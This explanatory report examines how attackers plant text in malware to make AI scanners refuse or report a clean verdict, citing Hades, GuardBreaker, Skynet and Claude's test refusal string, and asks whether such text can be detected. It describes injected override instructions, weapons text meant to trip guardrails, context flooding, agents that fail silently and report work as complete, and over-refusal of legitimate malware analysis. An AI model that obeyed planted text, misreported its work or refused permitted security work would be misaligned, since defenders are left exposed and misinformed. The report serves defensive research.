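# Whether attacks that exploit AI guardrails become detectable signatures

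## Guardrails, refusals and planted text

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have guardrails, which are safety mechanisms that block certain content, such as instructions for building weapons. A triggered guardrail produces a refusal, in which the AI system declines to answer or stops partway through. In 2026 security researchers found attackers using refusals to avoid inspection. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malware developer who put text about nuclear and biological weapons into spyware, apparently so that an AI system inspecting the file would refuse to continue. The security company ESET found the same trick in a script aimed at a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker.

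Planted text is any text that an attacker puts in a file, web page or document to change what an AI reader does. Trigger text is planted text meant to make a guardrail fire. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from the threat-research group Cisco Talos, uses the broader term "AI-analysis evasion" for malware that carries natural-language text written to influence automated analysis.

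### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. Its input is a single sequence of tokens containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents the system has fetched, and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers divide this sequence with role tags, which label each part by its source, such as the user or a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer a passage's source largely from its style, and that when the style and the tag conflict, models tend to go by the style.

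In prompt injection, an AI system treats text planted in its data as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. According to David C, the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token.

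The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a study from the software company JFrog, calls the two the same mistake. They share a cause, but the defence against SQL injection does not work against prompt injection. Programmers protect databases with parameterised queries, which set the structure of a command before the user's text goes in, so the database cannot read that text as part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. David C therefore thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix that may never come.

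Models can confuse pasted text with the user's own words even when there is no attacker. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models a text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model; one turned a user's complaint about a bad night's sleep into part of a technical question. A blank line before the remark made no useful difference. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, and adding an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers brought both to zero. These results are encouraging, but the remarks were harmless and not written to defeat the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language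 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates markers, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

### Two kinds of guardrail

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of them and rewarding it for declining. The trained model then writes its own refusals, usually as a sentence or two of apology. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, call this training safety alignment and distinguish it from external filters that run while the model is in use. These filters range from lists of banned words to separate language models, such as Llama Guard, that classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

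Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an external guardrail that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier examines the incoming prompt, then evaluates each new batch of output tokens together with that prompt as the model answers. To save computing power, a lightweight first stage checks the model's internal activity on all traffic. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a second stage, which uses more computing power and can block them.

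A separate classifier can trigger a refusal even when the model is analyzing the file correctly. In June 2026, Cohen gave several AI systems a malicious file containing trigger text and watched their answers as they were generated. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the guardrail replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. In a trained-in refusal, by contrast, the model itself treats the file, or part of it, as something to decline.

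### Missed harms and false alarms

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A false negative occurs when it lets a dangerous request through, and a false positive occurs when it blocks a harmless one. Many classifiers compute a score for each request and block those that score above a threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more harmful requests will also block more harmless ones.

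Most research on attacking guardrails has concerned jailbreaks, which exploit false negatives to get a model to give forbidden help. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could exploit false positives instead, by finding a piece of text that makes the guardrail block a harmless request when added to it. Ideally for the attacker, the same text would work on every harmless request the user might send. In the scenario they studied, the attacker first had to get the text into the user's requests, for example by tampering with a configuration file on the user's computer. When an AI scanner checks malware, the malware's author can skip this step, because the scanner itself copies the file into the request.

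A classifier that flags planted text resembling a request for help with a nuclear weapon is still raising a false alarm. It recognises the topic correctly but misjudges the exchange as a whole, because the person running the scanner wants to know whether a file is dangerous, and answering that question would harm nobody.

Guardrails raise false alarms much more often in some kinds of work than in others. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system, which guards against weapons of mass destruction, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Those figures are averages over everything customers send. Security work looks much more like what guardrails are meant to block, because defenders have to discuss attacks in the same terms as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a college competition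 in which student teams defended live computer systems. Every prompt was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest.

Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and counted evasive or watered-down answers as refusals, so their percentages don't indicate today's rates. But the problem persists. On its *Cyber Verification Program* help page, updated in October 2026, Anthropic warns that safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, and invites security professionals to apply for versions that block less.

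### A file on its way through a scanner

An AI scanner is a security tool that uses a language model to judge whether a file is malicious. Many software teams run one on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. Malware authors scramble their code to evade scanners that rely on fixed rules, but Cohen notes that a language model can often work out what scrambled code is for, or at least flag it as suspicious.

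A hypothetical package called tidy-dates is advertised as a tool for putting dates into a standard format. Its main file opens with a long comment, the kind of text programmers normally use to explain their code, but this one is written to resemble a request for help with a weapon. Below it are some genuine lines for formatting dates, followed by a long scrambled string that unpacks itself during installation and steals the user's passwords. The computer skips the comment when it runs the package, but a language model reads it along with the rest of the file.

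The scanner extracts the text of tidy-dates and puts it in a prompt after the operator's fixed instructions, which tell the model that it is a malware analyst and ask whether the file is dangerous. A guardrail that runs as a separate classifier may block the prompt immediately or stop the model partway through its response. A model with only its trained-in caution may mistake the comment for a user's request and refuse. Cohen points out that a classifier weighing the whole input can fire wherever the comment appears in the file. Attackers still have a reason to put it at the top, because some tools read a file in order and will stop before they reach any code.

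The model returns a verdict of malicious or clean, usually with reasons, unless a guardrail fires. In that case, the software around the model has to handle the package without a verdict.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal that the model writes itself reaches the calling program as ordinary text. When a classifier steps in, the program receives a technically successful response, with "refusal" listed as the reason it stopped. A monitoring system that counts only errors will miss these refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that if the classifier fires before the model has produced anything, the response has no content.

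Suppose the scanner blocks a package only if the model's reply contains the word "malicious". Neither an empty reply nor an apology contains that word, so tidy-dates goes through. Engineers say that such a pipeline fails open, meaning that it lets an item pass when its check returns no result. A pipeline that fails closed would hold the package until something else had examined it, and both Cohen and ESET recommend further checks whenever the model gives no answer. Those checks might be a conventional scan, a trial run on an isolated machine or a review by a human analyst. Anthropic also lets customers have a refused request retried automatically on another of its models. All of these measures take time or money, and because guardrails sometimes block harmless files, the operator needs them even when nobody is attacking.

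The gap can be harder to notice when an AI agent runs the whole process without a person watching. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent that meets a refusal may fail silently and report its task as complete.

### A wrong verdict or no verdict

An attacker may plant text to make an AI scanner reach the wrong verdict. The comment in tidy-dates could have described the package as a harmless test file and told the scanner to report no problems. In the earliest case Fetterman records, a script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer carried a comment calling it a prime number generator, although it contained no code to generate primes. Such an attack works only if the model accepts a false statement or follows an instruction in the file.

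The attacker may instead want no verdict at all. That was the purpose of the text Cohen analysed, which came with self-spreading malware called Shai-Hulud, and of GuardBreaker, which *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 31 August. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, only to trigger a guardrail in a pipeline that fails open. ESET classes GuardBreaker as a simple attempt at prompt injection, which fits when a model mistakes the comment for its user's request but fits less well when a separate classifier does the blocking. Even a model that kept data and instructions perfectly apart would deliver no verdict on tidy-dates if a classifier in front of it reacted to the comment, so progress against prompt injection would not by itself stop this attack.

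An attacker who plants text to keep a scanner from reaching a verdict may risk exposing the file. A false description of a program can pass for an ordinary comment, but text meant to trigger a guardrail has to resemble something forbidden, at least to the guardrail, and a package that formats dates has no obvious reason to mention nuclear weapons. Cohen therefore advises defenders to treat attempted manipulation as a tell, an observable feature more common in attacks than in harmless material. Fetterman goes further and argues that planted text must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. If so, defenders could turn the tell into a signature, a fixed rule that a program matches automatically, so a simple scanner could detect text meant to stop a more sophisticated one.

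David C, by contrast, advises against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a prompt injection in endless ways. Even text that a program can find easily is useful evidence only if it appears much more often in malicious files than in harmless ones, a comparison statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Does text planted to make an AI system stop reading give the attacker away?

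## Recorded attacks on AI scanners in 2025 and 2026

### Requests for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program named Skynet by its author to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as half-finished malware. The program looked for signs that it was running on a test machine, tried to read the user's private login key and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor, but it printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Its author had also included a passage of English, which had no function in the code, to tell any AI reader to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

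Skynet's author had encrypted most of the program's text to make analysis harder, but left this passage unencrypted so that a model could read it. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued their analysis. The researchers thought the wording amateurish and could not tell whether the author was serious, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a more careful attempt would have worked. They still expected imitators, because malware authors had found hundreds of ways to detect or escape sandboxes after security companies began running suspicious files in these isolated test environments.

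A similar message turned up in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. The package imitated an add-on for a popular code-checking tool. During installation, it copied the computer's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. The message, which the program did not use, stated that everything was legitimate and tested. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a user had uploaded the package in February 2024 and that it had 18,988 downloads.

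Koi Security, which found the sentence, doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a security tool. The download count doesn't help determine this, because the package could stay on npm without deceiving a scanner. npm had left it available even after a project that monitors open-source software identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024.

Koi had trained its scanner to look for code that tries to manipulate AI tools, and the scanner flagged version 1.2.1 because of the planted sentence. Vulnerability databases listed only the older version, so a programmer who relied on them would have had no warning about 1.2.1.

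### The test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic published a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that made Claude refuse. It let programmers building on Claude check that their software could handle a refusal without having to write a dangerous request. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag on purpose so that customers can check that the products are working.

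The string had the same effect when an outsider supplied it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could leave it for Claude to read, including support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and shared chats. Many applications send the whole conversation back to the model with each new question, so once the string was in the history, every later request failed until someone removed it. Olejnik describes an automated review of a design document or source code, which can end before any checks have run if the document's author hides the string in a footer or a comment.

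clawtom's post, written from the point of view of an AI agent, describes an attack of this kind from March 2026 or shortly before. Someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and every scheduled session that fetched the page ended there. The attacker needed only a Wikipedia account. Some website owners, including aphyr, experimented with the string on their own pages to stop Claude from reading them.

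There is much less evidence about malware. Frichette lists the technique as seen in the wild, with a reference to "vibe reversing" malware, but doesn't describe what the string did there. The string did stop Claude, but the well-described cases involve agents and chat sessions, and none shows a malicious file getting past a scanner.

The string was close to ideal as a signature because it was long, it was unlike anything a person would write by chance, and an attacker had to copy it exactly. Frichette advised developers to filter it out of any outside text before passing the text to Claude. The string stopped only Claude models, so a scanner built on another company's model would have kept running, and an attacker who saw a system halt would learn that the system used Claude.

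According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. Anthropic lost little by doing so, since the string was only a testing aid. It can't do the same with text about nuclear weapons, because the guardrail exists to block requests for help with such weapons.

### Hades

The spyware that Schneier on Security described belonged to Hades, a wave of the Shai-Hulud malware that hit PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, in June 2026. Shai-Hulud steals programmers' access keys and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then steal more keys. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026), an analysis from the security company Endor Labs, reports that on 8 June the attackers took less than a minute to publish infected versions of six packages used in genomics and related research. When a researcher's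 program loaded one of these packages, it also ran a JavaScript file called _index.js, which collected passwords and keys for cloud services, code repositories and AI coding assistants.

The first 99 lines of _index.js were a comment styled as a classified briefing. It declared that the AI system's safety rules were suspended and asked for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The working code was all on line 101. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, if a scanner fed the start of this file to a language model, the model might refuse, become confused about its task, or settle on a verdict before it reached the malware. Socket, which sells software security tools, adds that conventional detection still worked, using fixed rules, tests for scrambled code and observation of the program's behaviour.

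StepSecurity, a company that protects the systems developers use to build software, gives a different account of the text at the top of _index.js. It says the attackers told the model to ignore the scrambled code, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a favourable report. If so, they wanted a clean verdict, as Skynet's author did. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* also says the attackers used the text to request a clean verdict, but it cites StepSecurity for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

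The attackers may have used more than one version of the text. They were clearly varying other parts of the attack, since Socket found three different ways of launching the malware within the campaign. Zscaler also lists two copies of _index.js with different hashes (short codes calculated from a file's exact contents). But this doesn't show whether the text differed, because the attackers encrypted each copy with its own key, which alone would change the hash. Alternatively, a single comment may have served both purposes. Socket describes fake system instructions as well as content meant to set off a guardrail, and the two companies could have summarised different parts of it.

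Cohen's tests, in which guardrails blocked some AI systems, showed that the comment could work, but none of the companies names a scanner in real use that let Hades through because of it. Raj reports that stolen data began to arrive in the attackers' account on GitHub, a site for hosting code, within 20 minutes of publication, and that the account created 30 repositories in three and a half hours. But the victims may have installed the packages without any AI scan, so the theft does not show whether the comment worked.

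The comment doesn't seem to have exposed the packages either. PyPI quarantined all six within 30 minutes of publication, after Endor Labs reported them. Raj calls the upload method an immediate red flag, because the attackers used Bun, a program for running JavaScript, instead of the usual Python publishing tools. The new version numbers also had no counterpart in the projects' public source code. Raj's recommended detection rules cover these two features and the near-simultaneous publication, but not the weapons text. Cohen likewise credits ordinary signals with catching the file that JFrog analysed. The package containing it supposedly held only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, but it launched a program during installation.

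Defenders therefore hardly needed the weapons text to detect the attack. It could be more useful for detecting a later attack without the other mistakes, and Zscaler expects other groups to adopt the campaign's techniques. The group behind the earlier waves had published the worm's complete source code in May 2026 and offered a prize to whoever used it in the largest attack.

### GuardBreaker

Hades was aimed at anyone who installed the infected packages, whereas the GuardBreaker script was meant for a single target in Ukraine. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually attacks transport and energy organisations. According to Markovic, the group breaks into networks and hands the useful ones to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence.

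The planted text was a comment in a script written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. It was a plain request for help building a nuclear weapon, without the mock-official framing that Raj found in Hades. The rest of the script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that UAC-0099 uses to load more malware onto a computer. As far as ESET knows, no other group uses MATCHBOIL, so the script would have pointed to UAC-0099 even without the comment.

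ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. This fits the group's other recent attacks, which checked whether analysts' tools such as IDA and Wireshark were running. But a comment takes almost no effort to add, so an attacker might include one in case it helps. The comment is therefore weak evidence that the target used an AI scanner, and ESET doesn't report that it stopped an AI scanner.

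Other groups may also have been experimenting. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 2026) says that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

### Filling the context window

An attacker can also try to overload a scanner with more text than its language model can process at once, a limit known as the context window. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before a malicious script. At five tokens each, 40,000 repetitions would come to 200,000 tokens, or several hundred pages. A scanner that cuts off its input at a fixed length might never reach the script, while one that tries to read everything might fill its context window or fail with an error.

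Socket describes a package that appears to be the same one. It says the package was a test of AI malware scanners that combined this flooding with prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety mechanisms, and scrambled code. A scanner that resisted one of these methods might still have failed because of another, but neither company's description shows that this happened.

There is better evidence that malicious code is harder for AI scanners to detect in large files generally. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that AI detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files over 3 megabytes, whatever comments they contained. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, gives two reasons. Big bundles of library code use up the context window, and even when everything fits, a few malicious lines are hard to find among so much harmless code. The _index.js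 file in Hades was about 5.4 megabytes, so a model might have missed the malicious code even without the weapons text.

Cloudflare's result also suggests that an attacker could flood a scanner less conspicuously with genuine library code than with a repeated phrase. A simple program can detect a phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, which few legitimate packages would contain. Library code takes up just as much room, and many legitimate packages contain a lot of it.

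### The cases compared

The table lists the two accounts of the Hades text separately because it isn't clear whether they describe the same comment. "Free" wording means the attacker could have written the text in many other ways.

| Case | Reported | Aim | Where the text sat | Wording | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | June 2025 | Clean verdict | Text inside a compiled program | Free | Failed against two models |
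| Imitation ESLint package | December 2025 | Clean verdict | Unused text in the source code | Free | None; the text exposed the package |
| Claude test string | By March 2026 | No answer | Any text that Claude read | Fixed | Stopped Claude until Anthropic disabled it; little evidence from malware |
| Hades, weapons text | June 2026 | No verdict | Comment at the top of a JavaScript file | Free | Guardrails blocked some AI systems in tests; no known case in real use |
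| Hades, request for approval | June 2026 | Clean verdict | Top of a JavaScript file | Free | None |
| Repeated phrase | June 2026 | Malicious code out of the model's reach | Main JavaScript file | Free | None for this package; AI detection is poor in large files generally |
| GuardBreaker | August 2026 | No verdict | Comment in a VBScript file | Free | None |

Anthropic's test string was the only text that had to be written in one exact way and the only one with a well-documented effect outside a laboratory. Anthropic had designed it to work every time. Attackers who used other text had to guess what a model would obey or a guardrail would block, and they usually couldn't see whether they were right.

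Attackers sometimes reuse the same text across files, even though they could word it differently each time. StepSecurity reports that the packages it lists in the Hades wave carried an identical payload. A rule matching the comment in one package would probably have caught the others, at least until the attackers changed the text.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

All the planted texts in these cases are easy to recognise once a person sees them. This doesn't show that planted text is usually easy to recognise, because the table can include only attacks that someone noticed. In most cases, an analyst opened a malicious file and read the text. The exception is the case found by Koi's scanner, which was checking for attempts to manipulate AI tools.

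Suppose that attackers plant text in 100 packages, half of it crude and half well disguised. Analysts find 45 of the 50 crude texts and 5 of the 50 disguised ones, so 90% of the 50 cases they publish are crude. A reader might think that nearly all attacks are easy to detect, although half went undetected. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but any list of detected attacks is skewed toward crude ones.

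The Hades packages are somewhat better evidence of what attackers write than the package that Koi found. If Endor Labs noticed the upload method first, as Raj's account suggests, it would have caught those packages whether their planted text was crude or subtle, which makes them a fairer sample. An analyst still has to recognise the text as planted, however. A well-written comment that made a model misjudge the code could look like ordinary documentation, and the analyst might overlook it.

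Successful attacks are also less likely to be reported than failed ones. clawtom noticed a problem because session after session ended on the same page. When trigger text gets a package through a pipeline that fails open, there may be no such sign.

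## When planted text counts as evidence

Cohen advises defenders to treat an attempt to manipulate an AI scanner as a sign of an attack, whatever verdict the scanner reaches. A defender with a million unexamined packages has to infer from the text that a package is malicious, and the strength of that inference depends on how many harmless packages contain similar text. The advice seems more obvious when someone reads 99 lines about weapons at the top of a file they already know steals passwords.

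### Tells, signatures and anomalies

A tell is any feature that is more common in attacks than in harmless material, whether or not it looks sinister. A dependency on Bun, an ordinary program for running JavaScript, helped expose the package Cohen analysed because it was out of place there.

Whoever turns a tell into a signature, a rule that a program matches automatically, can make the rule narrow or broad. A narrow rule for Hades would look for one exact sentence from the comment. It would almost never match a harmless file, but the attackers could evade it by rewriting the sentence. A broader rule could look for the layout that Schneier on Security describes, in which a long comment with fake system instructions comes before a command that runs a scrambled string. This rule would still work if the attackers reworded the comment, but it would probably match more harmless files.

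Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for its setting, without a rule for the particular attack. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compared it with signature detection in 2000, before AI scanners, in software that watches computer networks for break-ins. According to the paper, anomaly detection can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it uses a lot of computing power, and a patient attacker can accustom the system to bad behaviour. Signature detection is quick and reliable against known attacks, but it misses unknown ones and needs frequent updates.

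The comment in GuardBreaker could have set off either kind of detector. A rule that searches scripts for requests to build nuclear weapons is a signature. A program that has learned only what VBScript files normally contain might flag the same comment because such files seldom include conversational requests. It would also flag a request about another forbidden subject or a programmer's harmless joke. Whether a comment is unusual depends on where it appears. Hades infected genomics packages, where a comment about dangerous microbes is less out of place than in tidy-dates, the invented package for formatting dates.

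In March 2026 Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with "Notice to AI" comment blocks meant to sway its detection systems. A program can easily match that phrase. But programmers now routinely write notes to AI coding assistants, often in files with standard names such as AGENTS.md, so a note to an AI is weak evidence of an attack by itself. A useful detection rule would have to be based on the note's instructions to the AI.

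Even Claude's test string, which was close to ideal as a signature, could be weak evidence of an attack if enough harmless pages and programs contained it.

### From a tell to a signature

Cohen's advice goes no further than suspicion. Four premises would together support the stronger claim that attacks on guardrails give themselves away:

1. A guardrail reacts to something in the text, so another detector can find it too.
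2. Such text is rare in harmless files of the same kind.
3. The defender looks for it by a route that the guardrail cannot cut off.
4. The attacker has no cheap substitute that works as well and shows less.

If all four are true, the defender can use the text that the attacker planted to stop the scanner as a signature to search for.

The first premise is close to true by definition, because a guardrail that fires has responded to its input, and a defender with access to the same guardrail can use it as a detector. But the guardrail may react to a combination of features that nobody can reduce to a short rule, and part of Anthropic's system reads the model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot see.

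The third premise depends on how the defender builds the scanner. A program that searches for fixed phrases has no guardrail, so it cannot refuse a file, but a second language model might stop at the same comment as the first. In Cohen's tests of the Shai-Hulud file, Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every set-up, and Gemini's blocked it when a program sent the file but not when the chatbot was used. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the scrambled code. A defender could therefore have found the text by using a different company's model, although Cohen expects such results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

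The fourth premise concerns what attackers do next. If a false description of the program works as well as trigger text and attracts less attention, attackers will switch to it, and a rule that detects trigger text will match nothing.

If the second premise is false, a defender can find every planted text and still not know which files are malicious.

### How much a match proves

The likelihood ratio of a feature is the number of times more often it appears in malicious items than in harmless ones. A defender also needs the base rate, the share of all items examined that are malicious. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of malicious items divided by the number of harmless ones:

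odds that a matching item is malicious = odds that any item is malicious × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with M for malicious, H for harmless and T for an item that contains trigger text:

P(M | T) / P(H | T) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(T | M) / P(T | H)]

In an invented example, a public collection holds 1,000,000 packages, of which 1,000 are malicious. Trigger text appears in 5% of the malicious packages and in 1 of every 100,000 harmless ones. A search for the text matches 50 malicious packages and about 10 harmless ones, so about 83% of the matches are malicious. The text is 5,000 times as common in malicious packages as in harmless ones (the likelihood ratio), so a match raises the odds that a package is malicious from 1 to 999 to about 5 to 1.

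The answer is very sensitive to the rate among harmless packages. The table changes only that number.

| Harmless packages with trigger text | Harmless matches | Likelihood ratio | Matches that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 50 | 5% |

In the last row, which might describe some collections of web pages, trigger text is still 50 times more common in malicious items than in harmless ones. A match is therefore evidence of malice, but 19 of every 20 matches are false alarms.

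Rates this low are hard to measure. If a defender checked 100,000 harmless packages and found no trigger text in any of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, only about 63% of matches would be malicious. The published accounts of Hades and GuardBreaker describe malicious files but don't report how often trigger text appears in harmless ones, so they don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

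The rule also misses 950 of the 1,000 malicious packages because they contain no trigger text. When a package doesn't match, its chance of being malicious falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%. Attackers can lower the share of malicious packages that match without changing the text. Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots* reports that the attackers sometimes put the malware and the code that loads it in separate packages that people often install together. A comment in the malware's package would not help a rule catch the package containing the loading code.

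Axelsson worked through the same problem for break-ins, using the example of a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of those records belong to an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of the alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of the intrusion records.

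These percentages matter because people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson had no experiments on computer security to draw on, but cited research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, a security team would trust the rule in the second row of the table and ignore the one in the third.

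That standard applies when a person must handle each alarm. A scanner could instead send every matching package to an isolated machine for a trial run, which would take few resources for about 1,050 packages out of a million. A tell that is too weak to justify blocking a package can still be good enough to select packages for closer examination.

A defender can also combine features, as spam filters combine the probabilities of words. Suppose a package contains trigger text with a likelihood ratio of only 50 and also runs scrambled code during installation, which we give an invented likelihood ratio of 100. If the two features occur independently among malicious packages and among harmless ones, their ratios multiply to 5,000, and the chance that the package is malicious returns to 83%. But the features may not be independent. A collection of malware samples for training analysts would contain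 both planted text and scrambled code, so multiplying the ratios would make it look much more suspicious than it is.

### Website owners who turn AI readers away

The clearest harmless use of trigger text is to keep AI systems from reading a website. Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of AI-generated spam, put Claude's test string on every page of a blog. When a reader asked whether the string would also make Claude refuse to work on code repositories, Aphyr thought it probably would and was inclined to try it.

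cerement (2026), in *of agents and refusals*, printed the string on a personal web page in February and considered the same use. The easiest method was to paste it into CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude reads when it works on a project. But cerement worried that the file's mere presence would make other programmers think the code was written with AI, and doubted that this was worth it to keep out one company's model. Such reluctance may keep the string rare in code even where its owners dislike AI.

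Researchers had proposed a similar use before the string became well known. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a chosen string appeared, using data in which 0.1% of the text was planted. The string triggered gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, even after the models were trained further as helpful and harmless chatbots. They suggest that publishers could put such a string in their pages to stop AI systems from using copyrighted text. Publishers would first have to get the planted text into the model's training data, whereas Anthropic's test string needed no such preparation.

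In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Some site owners had asked AI systems to stay away. One owner tried to lure AI readers to a page that never stops sending text, which might exhaust the AI or make it time out. The effect would resemble that of the npm package that repeated a phrase tens of thousands of times, but the site owner wanted to be left alone and had no malware to hide.

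### Tests, filters and security writing

A careful developer who followed the advice on testing refusals in Anthropic's documentation could end up with Claude's test string in a project's test files.

Software that protects AI agents from the string may have to contain it too. After someone used the string to stop an AI agent on Wikipedia, clawtom (2026), in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, proposed code for the agent software NanoClaw that would remove the string from web pages before Claude read them. A reviewer pointed out that the first version had no effect because mistakes in the field names made the software discard the cleaned text and pass on the original. The reviewer also noted that the string was now in a public repository and recommended moving it to a settings file. That would have made the code tidier, but a scanner that examined the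 whole project would still have found the string.

Matching the string cannot distinguish a developer's test from an attack, because the text is identical in both. Telling them apart requires information about who put the text there, or at least whether the file is part of a test.

Security researchers reproduce attacks to explain them. Frichette's article about the test string, for example, prints it in full. A report on web-based prompt injection from Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, begins with instructions, apparently addressed to AI readers, not to follow the commands below. These instructions are planted text by the definition used here because they are meant to change what an AI reader does, but their purpose is to protect that reader from the examples in the report.

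Most of the matches in a simple search were harmless, including research papers, educational posts and security articles, so Google used three steps. A program searched for common phrases, the language model Gemini classified each passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the results. The second step is a form of anomaly detection, and trigger text could interrupt it. A defender who copied this design for malware would need to keep the first step's matches even when the model refused to assess them.

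### How common planted text is on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often such text occurs. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and found matches on 20,350 pages, or about 1 in 59,000. Two reviewers then classified the matches in groups of similar passages. Of the 27,860 matching passages, 12,075 (43%) functioned as instructions to an AI system. The rest appeared in text such as tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles.

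The invented rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore far too high for the web as a whole, at least for these phrases, though it could still be right for some parts of the web. The confirmed passages came from only 285 of the nearly 25 million hosts in the crawl, so they were very common on a few sites and absent from almost all others. The study also could find only the wording on its list, and it looked for text that gives an AI system new instructions, which is closely related to trigger text, rather than text about weapons.

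Even at this low rate, a match on the web is weak evidence that a page is dangerous. The study added results from two more search services, bringing the total to 22,423 matching pages. At most 10 of these pages had text meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, and 141 had text meant to make an AI system run harmful commands. Together these are less than 1% of the matches. Harmless matches were about as rare as in the 83% example, but dangerous pages were much rarer than malicious packages were in that example.

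The percentage rises under a broader definition of "malicious". Adding pages with text meant to win promotion or favourable reviews from AI systems brings it to about 6%. Adding every page that Khodayari and colleagues class as an attempt to disrupt AI systems brings it to as much as 38%. Most of those pages contained instructions to produce useless output, such as a list of random numbers. But site operators had placed 78% of the confirmed passages in the study, and many of them may only have wanted to frustrate AI systems collecting their content. A company that collects web pages might call this sabotage, but a malware scanner should not flag such a page, because it poses no danger to visitors.

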